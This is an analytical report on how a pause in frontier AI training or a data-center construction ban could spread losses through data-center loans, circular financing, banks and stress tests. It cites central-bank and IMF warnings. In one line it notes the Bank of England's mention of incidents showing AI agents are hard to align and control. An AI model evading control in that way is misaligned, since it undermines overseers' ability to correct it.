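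The neocloud CoreWeave has a different kind of protection, a promise from Nvidia to buy its unsold computing capacity until 2032, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). CoreWeave may need that promise because one of its loans lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract supporting it.

Without a guarantor, an owner would have to find another user for the chips. Chips that train models can usually run them too, and for most of 2026 labs could not get enough computing power to serve their customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found in April that even record spending was not buying enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In the third quarter Anthropic took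 delivery of $5.0 billion of computing under short-term deals, which cost it significantly more than its long-term contracts. But if training stopped, Anthropic could serve customers from its research chips and let the expensive deals lapse.

That shortage is the best reason to expect only modest losses, but it might not last through a pause. Demand has grown partly because models keep improving, and all the labs would be trying to reuse their training chips at once. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by only about four months in early 2026. If a pause did not cover their developers, these cheaper competitors could catch up, and the labs could lose much of their power to charge high prices within a year. The chips might still be busy running cheap models for customers who pay less, but their owners would have to accept lower rent.

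### A $10 billion site

This example uses invented round numbers. A developer builds a site for $10 billion, enough for about a quarter of a gigawatt at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. It puts in $2 billion of its own money and borrows the other $8 billion at 8% interest, repaid in equal annual payments over ten years. Its debt service, the interest and principal it owes each year, is about $1.19 billion. The tenant pays $1.6 billion a year in rent and covers the running costs, so the rent is 1.34 times the debt service.

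Borrowing 80% of the cost is aggressive but realistic. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, cites research that puts the usual share at 65% to 75%, and the share for the vehicle behind Meta's Hyperion campus as high as 90%. Hyperion also has a thinner margin than the invented site, with only $1.12 of available cash for every $1 due, according to an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that Schmedders cites. However, Hyperion's lenders also have Meta's guarantee.

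A typical loan of this kind requires the owner to keep its cover above a minimum, say 1.2. If cover falls below that, the lenders can usually stop the owner from taking profits out of the project, demand more capital or renegotiate the terms. They often agree to wait, because the owner has not yet missed a payment. In the illustration, rent has to fall by about 11% to cause a breach and by about 25% to leave the owner short of cash. Weaker terms would let problems build up unnoticed for longer, and Asthana (2026) warns in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* that competition among lenders is already testing their protections.

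Suppose the tenant negotiates a 40% rent cut, to $960 million a year. Cover falls to 0.81, and the owner's income is about $232 million a year less than its debt payments. If the lenders seize the site at once and sell it for $5 billion, they lose $3 billion and the developer loses its entire $2 billion.

Lenders who trusted the tenant would do better to wait and accept the lower rent. Ten years of rent at $960 million a year is worth about $6.4 billion today at 8% interest, so they would lose about $1.6 billion instead of $3 billion. But the chips may be out of date in five years, which makes ten years of rent hard to count on, and some lenders might need their cash sooner.

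If a guarantor covers the shortfall, the lenders lose nothing. The guarantor pays either $232 million a year while the site keeps running or $3 billion after a sale. The yearly payments have a present value of about $1.6 billion, so the guarantor would much rather keep the site running. A guarantee therefore makes a forced sale less likely and protects the lenders if one happens.

The four kinds of pause lead to very different results. The table assumes a lab as the tenant, a loan with no guarantor, and rent that can change. In practice, a fixed lease would delay any rent cut until the tenant renegotiated or defaulted, or the lease ended.

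| Kind of pause | Assumed change in rent | Yearly rent | Cover | Result for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab stops and a rival takes its space | Down 10% | $1.44 billion | 1.21 | No breach |
| Training pause | Down 40% | $0.96 billion | 0.81 | Missed payments, and a $3 billion loss in a forced sale |
| Training cap somewhat below today's largest runs | Down 15% | $1.36 billion | 1.14 | Breach, but the owner pays in full |
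| Ban on new data centers, finished site | Up 10% | $1.76 billion | 1.48 | A safer loan |
| Ban on new data centers, half-built site | No rent | $0 | 0 | Loss of most of the money lent so far |

The 40% cut in rent in the training pause assumes that half the site's chips were doing R&D and that only a fifth of those find inference work at the old price. If half of them found such work, rent would fall by 25%, and the owner could just about pay its lenders. With a tenant that uses three-quarters of its computing for R&D, as Anthropic may do, about two-thirds of the R&D chips would have to find such work for the owner to pay its lenders.

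If only one lab stops frontier training, lenders' losses depend mostly on whether computing power is still scarce. In a shortage, a rival would probably take over the lab's data center space at close to the old rent. If no rival needed the space, the lab would have to keep paying rent from its savings and inference revenue, and the data center's owner would be relying on a single company that had just stopped trying to build better models.

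A training cap set too high to affect today's runs could still hurt the owner of a planned site. If the site was only worth building for a much larger run that the cap would forbid, the tenant might no longer want it.

### Why half-built projects are the most fragile

In the illustration, suppose a construction ban stops work after the project has spent $5 billion. The developer's $2 billion usually goes in first, so the lenders have provided the other $3 billion. If the unfinished buildings and equipment sell for $1 billion, the lenders lose $2 billion. They lose less money than in the forced sale of the finished site, but a larger share of what they lent (two-thirds instead of three-eighths).

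A half-built data center earns no rent, and finishing it takes more money. Any guarantee on its rent may not have started yet. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites that developers are building for Anthropic's use, Google will support the rent if the tenant, a cloud company called Fluidstack, stops paying. Epoch AI reports that this support begins only when each building's lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish construction.

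Lenders can reduce this risk by lending in stages. In the $34.5 billion chip deal, they release the money in about 16 portions as the chips arrive, so they never lend much before the equipment securing the debt has been delivered. The five data centers, by contrast, raised about $15.2 billion before construction began.

Contracts for future capacity also tend to include more ways to end the deal. Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments is subject to termination rights or depends on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, buildings or permits. One $34.9 billion part of Anthropic's agreement with Lambda, a neocloud, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. If lenders became too wary to finance suppliers, Anthropic could be released from some of these commitments, which would help Anthropic but leave the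 supplier with a partly built site and no customer. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) makes a similar point about deals that combine loans, insurance and payments tied to milestones, where the failure of one element can expose both the backers and the insurers to losses.

Lenders to Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico, have already faced a mild version of this problem. About 20 banks lent some $18 billion for it in 2025, relying on Oracle's promise to rent it. In the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans, which delayed the project. In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a clause that can excuse delays caused by events outside a company's control. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that the notice reserved Oracle's right to delay payments without canceling the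 lease, and that Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

Even so, the interest premium that investors demanded on debt for other planned Oracle sites jumped that morning, then fell partway back by the end of the day. Dubitsky (2026), a critic of Oracle's finances, reports in *AI Patient Zero* that the Jupiter loan had traded at about 90 cents on the dollar by November. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, reports that an unnamed holder put a dozen data-center loans up for sale that month, including part of the debt on a site where Oracle had issued such a notice.

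A local land dispute made the debt harder to sell, even though nobody had stopped training and Oracle had not defaulted. A national construction ban would create the same legal problem at many sites at once, so it could hurt construction lenders more than a training pause would.

### When loans come due

Owners often have to replace a loan before they have repaid all of it. If the $8 billion loan in the illustration fell due after five years instead of ten, with the same yearly installments, the developer would still owe $4.76 billion. If a pause had reduced the site's value to $5 billion by then, a new lender willing to advance 70% of that value would provide $3.5 billion, and the developer would have to find the other $1.26 billion. The developer could default even if the tenant had paid all its rent.

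Many real borrowers will face this problem soon. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Moody's has highlighted data-center loans coming due between 2027 and 2029, while the investment firms Blue Owl, Ares and Blackstone point to their tenants' long leases. A long lease helps if it outlasts the loan and the tenant can pay.

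The danger may have eased somewhat during 2026. PREA Quarterly (2026), a real-estate investment magazine, reports that one critic of the industry's financing now worries less about many loans maturing together, because developers have been selling bonds to pay for data centers. The critic still sees a mismatch between what borrowers own and when they must pay. In October, Elon Musk claimed that debt markets had almost completely closed to companies with little revenue outside AI data centers. Musk has an interest in saying so, because his company SpaceX competes with those companies for tenants, but neocloud bond yields that autumn gave the claim some support.

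Refinancing can fail even if no one defaults. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes long-term AI contracts as "quasi-credit". They raise the value of the companies that hold them, which lets those companies borrow and build more. If investors start to doubt that the contracts will last, the companies' values fall and they can borrow less. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that made investors question how much computing AI would need. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) treats the resulting fall in AI-related shares as a natural experiment. A pause would give investors a much more direct reason to question the need for computing.

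The doubts can also spread between projects that share a tenant. Schmedders notes that S&P gave Meta's credit a negative outlook and also lowered the outlook for the financing vehicles behind two Meta data centers. An investor who owned debt in both was less diversified than the names suggested.

To estimate how much such links matter, Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modeled a future in which AI proves less productive than expected, then ran the model again without letting missed payments pass between the key companies. Private losses were roughly 30% lower in the second run, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread across companies*. This implies that about 70% of the losses would occur without that contagion, because the assets would be worth less. They also found that existing projects have substantial equity to absorb losses, but that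 further building would rely more on debt. They didn't estimate how likely such a future is, and they modeled disappointing technology, not a pause.

### How circular financing feeds losses back

The companies that guarantee AI loans are often suppliers to the same labs, so a pause could hurt them twice. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased chips, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion just as it lost orders for the next batch. The IMF calls this kind of overlap "wrong-way risk", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Vamvakidis and Wu add that lower sales forecasts would reduce the value of the investments made in these deals and make the debt from them riskier.

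Google has several such ties to Anthropic. It sells Anthropic computing power, bought about $10 billion of its shares in 2026, has offered it more money, and backs the rent that Fluidstack pays on data centers for Anthropic's use. In a pause, Anthropic would still owe Google minimum payments, but Google's shares in Anthropic would probably be worth less and Google could expect fewer new orders. If Fluidstack also stopped paying rent, Google would have to help cover the cost of buildings that Anthropic no longer needed.

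Some of these losses would exist only on paper. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A fall in Anthropic's value could reverse gains like that without costing Amazon any cash. But Amazon might be less willing to invest more, and a lab that had counted on that money would have less to pay its other suppliers.

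Amazon could also make a cash shortage worse. It holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic, and Zinner reports that when they mature, Amazon can choose to collect by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. That would reduce Anthropic's debt but leave it less cash for rent and wages.

Neoclouds have fewer ways to absorb such a shock. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* reports that CoreWeave has $34 billion of lease payments scheduled through 2028. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns part of it and has promised to buy its spare capacity. If CoreWeave's customers left, Nvidia would have to pay to use chips it had sold, when few people wanted to buy new ones.

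Shared ownership also gives suppliers a reason to be lenient. Google and Amazon would gain little by demanding full payment for idle chips if that bankrupted a company they partly own, so they might accept less for a few years. A developer that owes its lenders $1.19 billion a year and owns no shares in its tenant could not easily afford to do the same.

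## What have the Bank of England, the IMF and other authorities warned about?

Central banks and the IMF have repeatedly warned about how companies are financing AI, and people who argue that AI is too big to pause can cite those warnings. But officials describe trouble that starts with disappointing profits or falling share prices, and they have not included a deliberate halt among their headline risks. Their warnings therefore support the argument only if a pause would affect investors and lenders in much the same way as those events would.

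### How the Bank of England's warning changed

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors threats to the UK financial system. In December 2025, its main concern about AI was high share prices. It judged that many valuations were "materially stretched", especially those of technology companies focused on AI, and that American shares were close to their most expensive since the dot-com bubble. It saw a heightened risk of a sudden, large fall in prices. Its second concern was debt, much of which had not yet been borrowed. The Bank cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside financing, mostly debt. If prices fell, losses on that lending could add to the threat to the financial system.

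The Bank's explanation of how a correction would reach the public could apply to a shock in any market. Banks and other investors would all try to reduce their risk at once by selling assets cheaply. British households and companies, including those with no connection to AI, would then find it harder and more expensive to borrow.

In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall if investors reassessed the prospects for AI. High share prices relied on forecasts of strong long-term profits, which in turn relied on companies finishing their data centers, investors continuing to pay for them, and the rest of the economy adopting AI quickly enough. The Bank said a fall might be worse because so many investors had made similar bets with borrowed money. Such borrowing had grown substantially since December, particularly among hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for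 institutions and wealthy clients.

In July the Bank also linked AI to government debt, a link that opponents of a pause could cite. Investors expected AI to raise economic growth, which would make government debts easier to carry. The Bank warned that "any negative change in expectations" could have wider consequences for sovereign debt markets. A pause could cause such a change even if no data center defaulted on its debt, and guarantees from Google or Meta would not prevent it. But in November the Bank said that the AI boom uses so much capital that it may be pushing up interest rates around the world. A pause would ease that pressure, so its overall effect on governments' borrowing costs is hard to predict.

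The November 2026 report put more weight on the links between markets. The Bank of England thought the rapid growth of "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" financing made stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. Morningstar also quotes the Bank as warning that financing commitments could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down". In a severe shock, investors who had lost money on shares might also cut their borrowing in other markets, including government bonds.

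Yet the same report contains some of the better evidence against alarm. Since July, investors had repeatedly changed their minds about how much AI companies would earn. Weaknesses that the Bank had already identified amplified some of the price moves, partly because hedge funds were reducing their borrowing, but spillovers between markets were limited and the UK financial system held up. Unlike most of the Bank's warnings, this judgement concerned events that had already happened. It is only a partial test, because the swings were brief and a pause could hold expectations down for much longer. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November and soon recovered part of it.

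In July the Bank also thought it more likely than in December that several things would go wrong together, and in November it saw the risk rising again. The reasons included AI, higher energy prices caused by war in the Middle East, higher government debt and higher interest rates. A pause that would be manageable in a calm year might do more damage under these conditions.

### What officials told Parliament

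Members of Parliament questioned four Bank officials about the July report. In the transcript, the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, agreed that risks to stability had increased since January and picked out two reasons, the Middle East and frontier AI. His concern about AI was cyberattacks, not data-center loans. His later remark that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly" doesn't support the financial argument either, because he was answering an MP who had asked why fewer of the Bank's staff were working on climate change.

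Bailey described the core banking system as resilient and said that British households and companies were not stretched by their debts. He was less comfortable about the growth in borrowing to buy shares by hedge funds and exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares. Banks ultimately provide much of the cash behind these trades, so trouble with the trades could spread to the banks.

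Data centers need a lot of water for cooling. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, said he was no expert on water but questioned whether the water system could support construction at the pace markets expected. His point applies equally to a ban on new data centers, because prices may fall if either a water shortage or a new law keeps builders from meeting the pace investors have assumed.

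### What turns a correction into a crisis

The IMF said in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* that a fall in AI-related prices, a jump in government bond yields or a wave of cyberattacks would not necessarily threaten financial stability, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (耿 and 刘, 2026, *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*). But it said any of these shocks could become systemic if existing weaknesses amplified it, and could then damage the supply of credit and seriously harm the economy.

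The April edition of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) had used the same framework, listing leverage, interconnectedness, and maturity and liquidity mismatches among the weaknesses that can amplify strains. A mismatch arises when, for example, a fund makes five-year loans with money that its own investors can withdraw every quarter. If investors want their money back, the fund may have to sell good loans at low prices to repay them.

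In October's report, Vamvakidis and Wu, both of the IMF, name "faltering AI investment and profitability" as the trigger for a correction. Investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares would be vulnerable, as would the companies in circular deals. Vamvakidis and Wu also describe two weaknesses outside the industry that could spread the damage. Pension funds and insurers that share asset managers might all sell at once. Private credit funds have promised to lend to some companies on demand, and if credit became scarce, many of those companies could request their loans at the same time. The funds would then be short of cash and less able to lend to the borrowers who needed it most. A manufacturer with no connection to AI might then be unable to get a loan, which would make the shock systemic.

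The European Central Bank (ECB), which serves the countries that use the euro, warns of a slightly different trigger. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that markets are vulnerable if news about "the rate and form of AI adoption" disappoints. Investors would then expect lower profits, and losses could spread to other kinds of assets and other countries. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) adds two more possible causes from the review: competition from cheaper AI models and concerns about financing. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the broadest version of the warning, that "a shift in the AI narrative" could abruptly change prices.

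The ECB did not expect euro-area banks to lose much directly from a correction in AI assets. But banks could still lose money through their close links with investment funds and other non-banks, which the ECB considered more vulnerable. It also said that optimism about AI was partly offsetting the effects of the energy shock. If that optimism faded for any reason, Europe would also feel more of the energy shock.

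The US Federal Reserve has described how trouble in AI could spread to the wider economy. AI investment had been an important driver of American growth in 2026, according to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, an article on the Fed's November report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. An unexpected fall in company profits could lower share prices, tighten credit and reduce investment, slowing the economy. Borrowing could make this worse, since hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013.

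The Fed was undecided about circular financing. In a downturn, the large companies that support smaller ones might absorb the losses and keep them away from the wider financial system. They might also turn out to be far more exposed than their reported debts suggest, and the same guarantee could have both effects. 樊 (2026) writes in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* that the Fed also compared the data-center boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. The hyperscalers' strong income from other businesses had limited how much they needed to borrow, at least until this year.

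### How likely the authorities think this is

The Bank of England's summaries give no probability that an AI correction will happen or that one would become systemic. Other officials have been similarly careful. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, thought disappointing returns "could" cause a large fall in share prices. She also thought complex financing made it harder to judge who might fail to pay whom. Stability reports exist to identify what might go wrong, so officials may include a risk even if they think it is unlikely.

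The most quoted figure comes from a survey of the Federal Reserve's market contacts. Lichtenberg reports that 87% of them named AI as a salient risk to the financial system in autumn 2026, up from 50% in the spring. The figure was 30% in autumn 2025, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The samples are tiny, however. The latest figure represents 20 of 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms, and the spring figure represents 10 of 20. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, which covers the spring survey, cautions that the answers do not represent the Fed's own views.

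The 20 people did not all have debt in mind. Their concerns included complex financing, high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks. 樊 reports that respondents mentioned AI most often but expected the worst consequences from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt.

The authorities also treat progress in AI as a threat to financial stability because of cyberattacks, which complicates the case against a pause. In July the Bank of England warned that frontier models were getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which significantly increased the risks to banks and payment systems. By November it was also pointing to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70% of cases so far in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw before its maker had any real time to fix it, more than double the 2021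 share.

Someone could also use these reports to argue that a pause would make the financial system safer. That argument has limits, since criminals could keep using existing models, and a pause that left out open-weight developers might do little about the models that worry the Bank most. But a warning that AI is a growing risk to financial stability doesn't by itself count against a pause, because the risk may come from the technology's progress.

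### Is a pause among the scenarios?

The Bank of England doesn't describe a government halt or a voluntary pause in the summaries of its December 2025 and July 2026 reports, or in its overall summary for November. The ECB's foreword doesn't mention one either, and its table of contents lists special features on AI adoption, cybersecurity and large share offerings, but none on a halt. Vamvakidis and Wu describe no such scenario in their account of the IMF's report. According to Lichtenberg, Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that staff had begun to model possible futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment. These reports are long, and a detailed chapter could still consider a halt in passing. But an authority that thought a halt was one of the main threats to stability would probably have said so in its summary or foreword.

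In November, Bailey came closer than most to describing the risks of a pause. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports his view that AI investment could endanger financial stability if markets overvalued the returns, profits arrived late or public trust weakened. A temporary pause would delay profits. The link to public trust is less clear. A serious accident might weaken trust and lead to a pause, but a pause might also help to restore it.

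A pause could still cause some of the events that officials name as triggers. The answers in the right-hand column below are inferences about a training pause at all frontier labs, not official judgements.

| Trigger | Who named it | Would a training pause set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect less revenue from AI | Bank of England | Yes, for revenue from models that labs have not yet trained |
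| AI investment falters | Vamvakidis and Wu | Yes, and this would be the most direct effect |
| Profits arrive late | Andrew Bailey | Yes, by roughly the length of the pause |
| Company profits fall unexpectedly | Federal Reserve | Probably for chipmakers; less clearly for labs, which could cut research spending as contracts allowed |
| Adoption disappoints | ECB | Partly, though customers could go on adopting existing models |
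| Cheaper models take customers | The Brussels Times, on the ECB | Yes, if the pause left out open-weight developers |
| Public trust weakens | Andrew Bailey | Unclear |

Opponents of a pause can reasonably cite these warnings, because a sudden pause would lower expected revenue and cut investment while leaving in place the borrowers, hedge funds and circular deals that worry officials. However, the warnings can't show how large the correction would be, because officials were considering a different cause.

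### How a pause would differ from a disappointment

When a technology disappoints, customers find it less useful than they hoped, and the companies selling it earn less than they planned. A training pause, by contrast, would at first leave customers with the same models and the same reasons to pay for them. Cheaper rivals might gradually reduce labs' income from those models, but that income would give labs and their lenders some time to adjust.

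A pause can also have an end date, and whether investors believe in that date could matter more than how far away it is. Suppose investors think AI's future income is worth $100 today, and they discount future money at 10% a year. If a disappointment permanently halves the income, the value falls to $50. If a pause delays all of it by two years, the value falls only to about $83, and income from existing models would make the loss smaller still. But if investors see only an even chance that training will ever resume after those two years, and expect no income if it doesn't, the value falls to about $41, which is worse than the disappointment.

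An end date for the pause would help lenders less than shareholders. Shareholders can wait two years for profits to recover, but a developer whose loan falls due in the second year would have to repay it before then. Lenders might extend the loan if they believed development would resume, so they would have good reason to care about how the pause was worded.

If governments announced a pause in advance, share prices would still fall, because investors would sell on the announcement or on the first credible rumor of one. A hedge fund that had borrowed to buy AI shares might have to find cash for its lenders that same day. Notice would be more useful to those with more time to act, such as a developer deciding whether to start a building or a bank deciding whether to renew a loan. It would also give central banks time to find out which borrowers had debts falling due during the pause.

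Finally, a government could lift a pause on training if the financial system began to fail, whereas it would have no comparable remedy if the technology turned out to be less profitable than investors had thought. Lifting the pause would not undo every loss, since some developers would already have gone bankrupt and some half-built sites would have new owners. But it could restore much of the expected demand for computing power if investors believed the government would not pause again.

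## Could banks and other lenders absorb the losses?

Banks could probably absorb the direct losses from even a severe AI bust. Shareholders, hyperscalers and several kinds of fund would lose money before banks lost money on most of their loans, and the largest American banks have passed an official stress test with bigger losses than AI debt alone is likely to cause. The greater danger is that lenders who don't know where the losses are might also stop lending to sound borrowers.

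### Who loses first

Shareholders take losses first because a company must pay its lenders before its owners. In the earlier example of a $10 billion site, the developer's $2 billion would absorb the first losses. Shareholders' losses usually don't spread to others, but they can reach banks if hedge funds or other investors borrowed to buy the shares and can't repay.

Hyperscalers are next in line for losses, through their rents, contracts and guarantees. Most are in excellent financial health. Morgan Stanley figures reported by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* put the stronger hyperscalers' debt at only 1.3 times their yearly earnings, or 0.4 times after subtracting their cash. If the $4 trillion of obligations counted by the Bank of England fell due evenly over 15 years, payments would be about $270 billion a year. Hyperscalers are spending roughly $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, so they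 could cover much of that by building less. The comparison is crude, because some of this year's spending is payment under those contracts.

But when a hyperscaler protects itself by building less, its suppliers lose income. The BIS warned that if hyperscalers slowed or halted their spending, "many borrowers across the supply chain could struggle to replace lost revenue", according to Fortune (2026). The hyperscalers' cash therefore reliably protects lenders whose loans they have guaranteed, but it is much less help to suppliers that were counting on new orders.

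Oracle is the weakest of the group financially, so lenders relying on rent from Oracle have less protection than those relying on rent from Microsoft. Fortune cites Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of AI spending, who points out that Oracle had negative cash flow of $23.7 billion in its 2026 financial year. The company also had nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

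The funds and insurers that hold the riskier slices of debt take losses after the shareholders and guarantors do. If a project owes $100 million, $15 million of it in the riskiest slice, a $10 million loss on the debt wipes out two-thirds of that slice, and the other lenders lose nothing.

The effect of this loss depends on whether a fund or an insurer takes it. A bond fund passes it on to its investors, whose holdings fall in value. An insurer owes its customers fixed payments, so the loss comes out of its own capital. 樊 reports that the Fed considers leverage at life insurers high by historical standards, which leaves them less room to absorb losses than a bond fund has.

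Banks are usually the last to lose money, because they tend to hold the safest slices of the debt or lend to funds that take the first losses. However, some banks lend directly to half-built projects, as about 20 did for Project Jupiter in New Mexico. A bank that planned to sell such a loan quickly may be stuck with it if buyers disappear, which would put it among the first to lose money.

### What the stress tests assume

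Regulators test whether banks could survive a crisis by modelling how a hypothetical one would affect their accounts. The usual measure is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets given more weight. The ratio rises with profits and falls with losses.

The IMF's latest global test had the most worrying result. Banks were resilient overall in its adverse scenario, but Vamvakidis and Wu report that banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. These banks could still be solvent, but they would have to rebuild their capital, most quickly by stopping dividends and lending less. If a fifth of the world's banking system cut its lending at once, the shock could become systemic.

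The scenario behind the earlier figure combined a recession with higher inflation and rising government bond yields, according to *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025), an IMF article that counted banks whose CET1 ratio fell below 7%. The IMF's *Online Annex Chapter 1* (2025) sets out the scenario as paths for economic growth, unemployment, interest rates and the extra yield on corporate bonds. AI borrowers would affect the result only as part of a general deterioration in corporate credit. For 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu likewise give no separate figure for losses on AI loans, but they warn that the weaker banks' links with funds and other nonbank lenders are deepening.

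The American test of June 2026 was more reassuring. It modelled 32 large banks in a severe global recession in which unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property lost 39% of its value, according to Barchart (2026). Corporate debt markets also came under heavy stress, and banks with large trading businesses faced a market shock and the default of their largest trading partner. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected more than $708 billion of losses, but the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell only from 12.8% to 11.2% because their income covered much of that amount.

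Most of those losses came from ordinary borrowers. Loans accounted for $625 billion of the total, and credit cards alone for nearly a third of all losses, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* (2026). An AI bust would hit different loans, such as those to developers, chip buyers and private credit funds. The annual test evaluates the large banks' exposures, according to EconoTimes, so it includes their AI loans. But the scenario contains no specific AI shock, such as a collapse in data center rents. The closest equivalents are the corporate debt stress and the trading partner's default.

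Two other findings justify a little caution. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the good result to the scenario's higher interest rates, which raised banks' income, rather than to better loans. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) show banks' actual combined capital ratio falling from 13.2% at the end of 2024 to 12.4% in early 2026, half the drop in the test's hypothetical recession. The ratio is still more than double its early 2009 level.

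In the scenario for the Bank of England's 2025 stress test, a global supply shock shrank the British economy by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5%, house prices fell by 28% and the Bank's interest rate reached 8%. The largest British banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, and none of them had to raise more capital. The Bank concluded that the banking system could keep supporting households and businesses under stress. This scenario, too, was a recession with no separate AI bust.

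In the same December 2025 report that warned about AI debt, the Bank of England lowered its capital benchmark for the banking system from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. These figures use a slightly broader measure of capital than CET1. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* describes this as the first reduction since the 2008 crisis. The cut suggests that the Bank did not expect AI loans to ruin British banks, and it is consistent with the warning if the Bank thought the danger lay mainly outside them. But it also allows banks to hold less capital against any losses that do occur.

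The IMF, by contrast, favours tighter rules on AI. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting leverage in AI and private credit, partly through extra capital requirements and concentration limits on banks' exposures to those sectors. This doesn't directly contradict the Bank's position, because a regulator could lower the general capital requirement and still require more capital for one risky kind of loan.

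The Bank of England is running a more relevant test, which examines how private markets would cope with a shock. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Bank plans an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter. Until then, the official tests provide much more information about banks than about the funds and insurers that would lose money before banks do.

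### A rough estimate of the losses

No official test isolates AI, so the table uses a rough calculation. The Fed estimates AI-related public debt at just over $1.1 trillion. Nobody has a good figure for private loans, so the table adds a guess of $900 billion to make a round $2 trillion. Each loss rate is the share of debt that defaults multiplied by the share of that defaulted debt that lenders fail to recover.

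The table then applies the same rates to all $1 trillion of large American banks' exposure to companies that help finance AI. This is deliberately harsh, because much of that exposure is very safe or does not depend on AI. The 32 banks in the Fed's test have very roughly $1.4 trillion of common equity.

| Case | Debt in default | Share lost on defaulted debt | Loss on $2 trillion of AI debt | Loss on banks' $1 trillion exposure | Share of banks' equity |
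|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | $60 billion | $30 billion | 2% |
| Middle | 25% | 40% | $200 billion | $100 billion | 7% |
| High | 60% | 50% | $600 billion | $300 billion | 21% |

The two columns of losses overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. In the high case, the banks' combined CET1 ratio would still be about 10%, down from 12.8%, even if they earned no profits in the meantime. That would be painful, and some banks would probably lend less, but a combined ratio of 10% is far from insolvency.

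The high case, an average loss of 30%, is also hard to reach. Investment-grade borrowers, mostly companies like Amazon and Alphabet, have issued about $368 billion of AI bonds in 2026, out of a total that EconoTimes puts at about $600 billion. If these borrowers account for three-fifths of all AI debt and repay in full, lenders would have to lose three-quarters of what they lent to weaker borrowers for the average loss to reach 30%.

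But an average can hide trouble at individual banks. If three banks had made most of the loans to half-built data centers, the system's 10% ratio would do little to protect them. The estimate also leaves out indirect losses. If falling investment caused a recession, people with no connection to the AI industry would miss credit card payments, and the Fed's scenario suggests that the resulting losses could exceed those on AI debt.

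### Why 2008 did more damage than 2001

The dot-com collapse is the closer precedent, since it also followed heavy investment in communications and computing. Companies worldwide defaulted on roughly $270 billion of rated bonds in 2001 and 2002, with telecoms companies prominent among them. If lenders recovered about a third of the money, they lost about $180 billion. The American economy is now about three times as large in dollar terms, so an equivalent loss today would be about $540 billion, close to the high case above.

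Yet that crash did not become a banking crisis. Only four American banks failed in 2001 and eleven in 2002. Axios' *The biggest sign of an AI bubble is starting to appear* (2025) attributes the dot-com bust to corporate debt and the 2008 crisis to housing debt. The two kinds of debt had very different owners. Mutual funds, insurers and pension funds held much of the telecoms debt, and most people who lost money on dot-com shares had bought them without borrowing.

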